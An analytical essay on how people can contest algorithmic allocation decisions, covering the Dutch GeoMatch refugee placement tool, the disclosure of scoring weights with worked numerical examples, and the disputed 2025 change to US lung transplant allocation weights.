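COA, the Dutch agency that houses asylum seekers, began developing a version of GeoMatch in 2021. The tool suggests which of 35 labor market regions a refugee should live in. *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues, 2026) examines how it works in practice, using 35 documents that the researchers and journalists from Follow the Money obtained through freedom of information requests. The documents include contracts, emails and risk assessments. The researchers read three especially closely: COA's project plan, the developers' technical documentation and an audit by the consultancy Deloitte.

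Before GeoMatch, the employee who interviewed a refugee also drafted a recommendation for a region. The employee considered job prospects, close family and medical needs, and could also consider more distant relatives as a softer criterion. Now GeoMatch gives the employee three suggestions after the interview, and the employee can add up to three more. A separate decision-maker chooses from the combined list, and the refugee has no direct part in the choice.

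The employees can't see which facts about a refugee influenced the suggestions. COA agreed with the developers not to give employees the charts that show how much each variable matters, arguing that focusing on individual predictions would give "an incomplete picture" of its aims. The work instructions also don't clearly explain how to tell refugees about the tool. Alajak and colleagues conclude that employees and refugees have become less able to contest a placement.

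The documents support this conclusion with respect to information, because people can't point out a mistake in reasoning they can't see. They don't show how often anyone challenged a placement, or succeeded, before or after the change. The researchers also acknowledge that they spoke to neither refugees nor caseworkers for the study. Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* quotes two of them as saying that human oversight "is eliminated altogether", which goes further than their own description of the process. Employees can still add three regions, though how much that matters depends on how often the decision-maker picks one of them.

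The study also provides grounds for challenging GeoMatch's proxies. The Dutch version counts a placement as successful if at least one member of the household finds any work, even for a day, within a year of moving into housing. Its training data leave out people who later moved to another region, as about 20% of refugees in the Netherlands do, so the model learns little from placements that people abandoned.

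Alajak and colleagues also argue that the tool hardly matches skills, because age, date of assignment and country of origin influenced its predictions more than experience in particular industries. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the charts split work experience among about a dozen industries, which makes each one look unimportant, and don't show whether a variable raises or lowers a prediction. The warning about discrimination has better support. A risk assessment by another consultancy, Berenschot, found that country of birth and language could indirectly indicate ethnicity or religion. According to a footnote in the developers' documentation, leaving out religion and ethnicity would lower the expected annual savings from €5.3 million to €4.5 million.

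Another complaint is that GeoMatch sends people with poor prospects to regions with poor prospects. Alajak says that a region goes to whoever has even a slightly better chance there, but a tool that maximizes total employment doesn't assign places that way. Suppose one refugee has a 50% chance of work in the first of two regions and 45% in the second, while another has 45% and 20%. If each region has one place, the tool sends the second refugee, who has the weaker prospects, to the better region, because the expected number of people in work is then 0.9 instead of 0.7. The first refugee couldn't work out the reason from their own personal data alone, because it depends on the other refugee. The Dutch tool's assignments also depend on simulated future arrivals and how full each region is.

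The developers' account, Stanford University's *Building Trustworthy AI to Support Migration Decisions*, doesn't mention the study. It emphasizes that placement officers can override any recommendation, and that the team trains them in what the tool leaves out and checks outcomes across groups. These measures address the charge that software makes the decision, but not the complaint that officers can't see the reasons for its recommendations. They also give refugees no way to contest a placement. Utrecht University reports that COA plans to introduce the tool on a large scale despite the criticism.

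Matching software could be improved instead of abandoned. Mohamed and Smith (2026), in *Ethically Informed Algorithmic Matching and Refugee Resettlement*, argue that well-designed matching can support larger and better-informed resettlement. But when Strasser Ceballos and Kern (2025) simulated GeoMatch with German survey data, the gains differed substantially depending on whether the target was economic or social integration. A refugee who can only correct facts about work experience cannot challenge the choice of target.

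### What disclosure must include

Suppose the office tells the family only that B scored 0.54 and that the weights are 0.5 for jobs, 0.2 for culture and 0.3 for family. The parents still can't tell whether C was a close second or came last, or what would have changed the result. They need every town's score on every criterion, the scales behind those scores and the facts that went into them. With that information, they can test the weights themselves. If the official moves an amount t from the weight on jobs to the weight on family, the totals become:

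- A: 0.50 − t
- B: 0.54 − 0.2t
- C: 0.38 + t

C overtakes B when 1.2t is more than 0.16, so t has to be more than 0.133. In other words, the official would have to move more than 13.3 of the 100 points of weight from jobs to family. At that point, living in the same town as relatives would make up for a drop of about 35 percentage points in the chance of work, instead of 18. (The weight on culture stays the same but becomes larger relative to jobs, so the best cultural life makes up for about 16 points instead of 12.)

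Moving weight the other way, from family to jobs, changes the result much sooner, and A wins after a shift of just over 5 points. A family that persuades the office to reconsider its weights therefore risks ending up in A, and it would not have known this if the office had disclosed only the scores for B and C. The family might do better to concentrate on the job forecast for C. Even a perfect score for cultural life would raise C's total only to 0.50, which would not be enough.

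The office should also say whether a constraint ruled out any town and whether a shortage of places affected the result. If the office kept the last place in C for a family that would gain more from it, the parents could successfully challenge every one of their own scores and still be sent to B. The office can explain this without revealing the other family's records, for example by publishing how much it assumed a place in C was worth to others.

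Some choices come before any of these numbers. Nederland Rechtsstaat, a Dutch legal site, recommends looking for contestable choices made when an agency commissions an algorithm, when developers build the model and when officials use it. For the Dutch GeoMatch, these would include making employment the goal, counting a day's work as success, and having a separate decision-maker choose the region. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Central Agency for the Reception of Asylum Seekers* has an overview entry for GeoMatch, last changed in August 2024, that gives only the aim, the status and the types of impact assessment. People can learn from the entry that the tool exists, but not how to challenge it.

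COA's concern about individual predictions has some basis, because a refugee who sees 45% for one region and 43% for another may put too much trust in a difference that the model can't reliably detect. But the office could give ranges, or say that the two regions are about equal. Disclosure can also encourage people to fake whatever earns points. That justifies checking claims about jobs and relatives, but not hiding the weights, which Canada publishes in full.

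### The lung weight that changed in 2025

Disclosing a weight lets people see what it does but doesn't give them the power to change it. US lung patients have been able to see every weight since the new score began in 2023. Closeness to the donor hospital, which the rules call placement efficiency, made up 10% of the total score.

In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the transplant network, OPTN, reported that more lungs were going to patients outside the order set by the score. Preliminary analyses linked the timing of this rise to the new score. On 20 November, OPTN's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on placement efficiency to 15% and cut each of the other weights to 85/90 of its previous value.

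The weight on waiting-list survival fell only from 25% to 23.6%, but it went from 2.5 times the weight on efficiency (25 ÷ 10) to about 1.57 times (23.61 ÷ 15). A hypothetical pair of patients who differ only on these two criteria shows the possible effect.

| | Waiting-list score | Efficiency score | Points under old weights | Points under new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer patient | 0.20 | 0.90 | 14.0 | **18.2** |
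| More urgent patient | 0.45 | 0.40 | **15.3** | 16.6 |

If the efficiency scores stay the same, the more urgent patient comes first under the old weights and second under the new ones. But the board also replaced the two scales behind those scores with a single one based on distance in nautical miles, so nobody can calculate the full change in the trade-off from the weights alone.

The board's best argument is that a ranking protects patients only if people follow it. When a lung goes to somebody far down the list, those higher up lose it for reasons that no published weight reflects. If people skip the order because of long distances, they should have less reason to do so when nearer patients rank higher. The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* also found that the new score brought benefits but was followed by longer travel and more out-of-order allocation.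 The timing doesn't prove that the score caused the rise, and OPTN itself expects the change to reduce the problem without ending it.

Patient groups objected to both the decision and the way the board made it. In a letter of 24 February 2026, supported by 17 other groups, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) wrote that the network's lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. The foundation asked whether there would be a public comment period and why the board had overridden its experts. According to the letter, out-of-order allocation of lungs had largely resolved itself, and modeling showed more deaths on the waiting list, particularly among patients who are hard to match because of blood type or short stature.

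The letter gives no figures for either claim. Its modeling comes from committee notes that it dates to 23 November, three days after the vote, so the notes don't establish what the board knew when it voted. The harm it describes is plausible, though. The weight on being hard to match fell only from 15% to 14.2%. Efficiency probably matters more, because hard-to-match patients often need a lung from far away, and a competing patient close to the donor can now get up to five more points for it.

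OPTN opened a comment period when the new weights were already in force. On 3 July 2026, several commenters asked it to restore the old weights. Two patients sent almost the same text, which drew on a further letter from the patient groups in April, so the number of comments is a poor measure of how many people reached that view independently. The comments from institutions are more informative. The University of Minnesota's lung transplant program supported efforts to reduce out-of-order allocation but wanted evidence that this change would work and would not harm patients who are hard to match.

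Organizations that recover organs from donors also had criticisms, although shorter trips would presumably make their work easier. Infinite Legacy supported the aim but objected to putting efficiency ahead of medical urgency. LifeLink of Georgia accepted that the final decision was the board's, but asked it to explain why it had departed from the committee's advice. LifeLink's criticism seems the fairest, since the board may have had good reasons but patients can't judge them without seeing them.

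In July 2026 the 15% weight was still provisional, pending OPTN's formal decision. Data could largely settle the dispute about its effects. OPTN could publish how often lungs went to patients out of order before and after November 2025, and how many people died waiting, broken down by blood type and height. If out-of-order allocation had fallen before the vote, the case for the emergency would look weak.

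### What each route has changed

Consultation has the weakest evidence of effect in these cases. Canada kept the sibling and spouse points after its 2026 survey, but this doesn't prove that the responses were the reason. The comments on lung allocation came after the change they concerned. Consultation is more likely to affect a decision if it takes place beforehand and the body in charge has to respond to the comments.

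Audits and outside research have had more effect, but only where the people running the system accepted the findings. OPTN corrected the lung score for patients with blood type O after analyses by the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, according to Shin and colleagues. The correction may have been incomplete, since the February 2026 review still found disparities for these patients. Amsterdam gave up an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud that it had hoped would avoid discrimination, according to the Pulitzer Center. The Dutch GeoMatch pilot, by contrast, went ahead after the warnings about ethnicity, and Stanford University now cites the project's audits and impact assessment as evidence of its safeguards. If nobody has to act on an audit, it can reassure the public about the problem it found.

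Litigation has produced the fastest change. Until 2017, lungs went first to patients in the donor's local service area, and these areas varied greatly in size and population. A patient in New York sued in November of that year. Within days, OPTN replaced the areas with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital for every lung patient in the country, again before hearing public comments. The 2025 procedure was therefore less of a break with the past than some of its critics suggest. But a court case needs a legal defect, such as an arbitrary boundary or a rule that bypassed Parliament. If a board properly adopts a weight of 15%, the weight may be lawful even if it is unwise.

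Organized protesters don't need to show a legal defect, so the lung patients could challenge the weight itself. Their campaign drew wider attention to the committee's opposition and may have helped secure the comment period, though by their own account the emergency procedure typically includes one. By July 2026 the campaign had not changed the weight. Families waiting for placement would find such a campaign much harder to run, because lung patients have national foundations and doctors who speak for them, while a family sent to B may not know the other families that wanted C.
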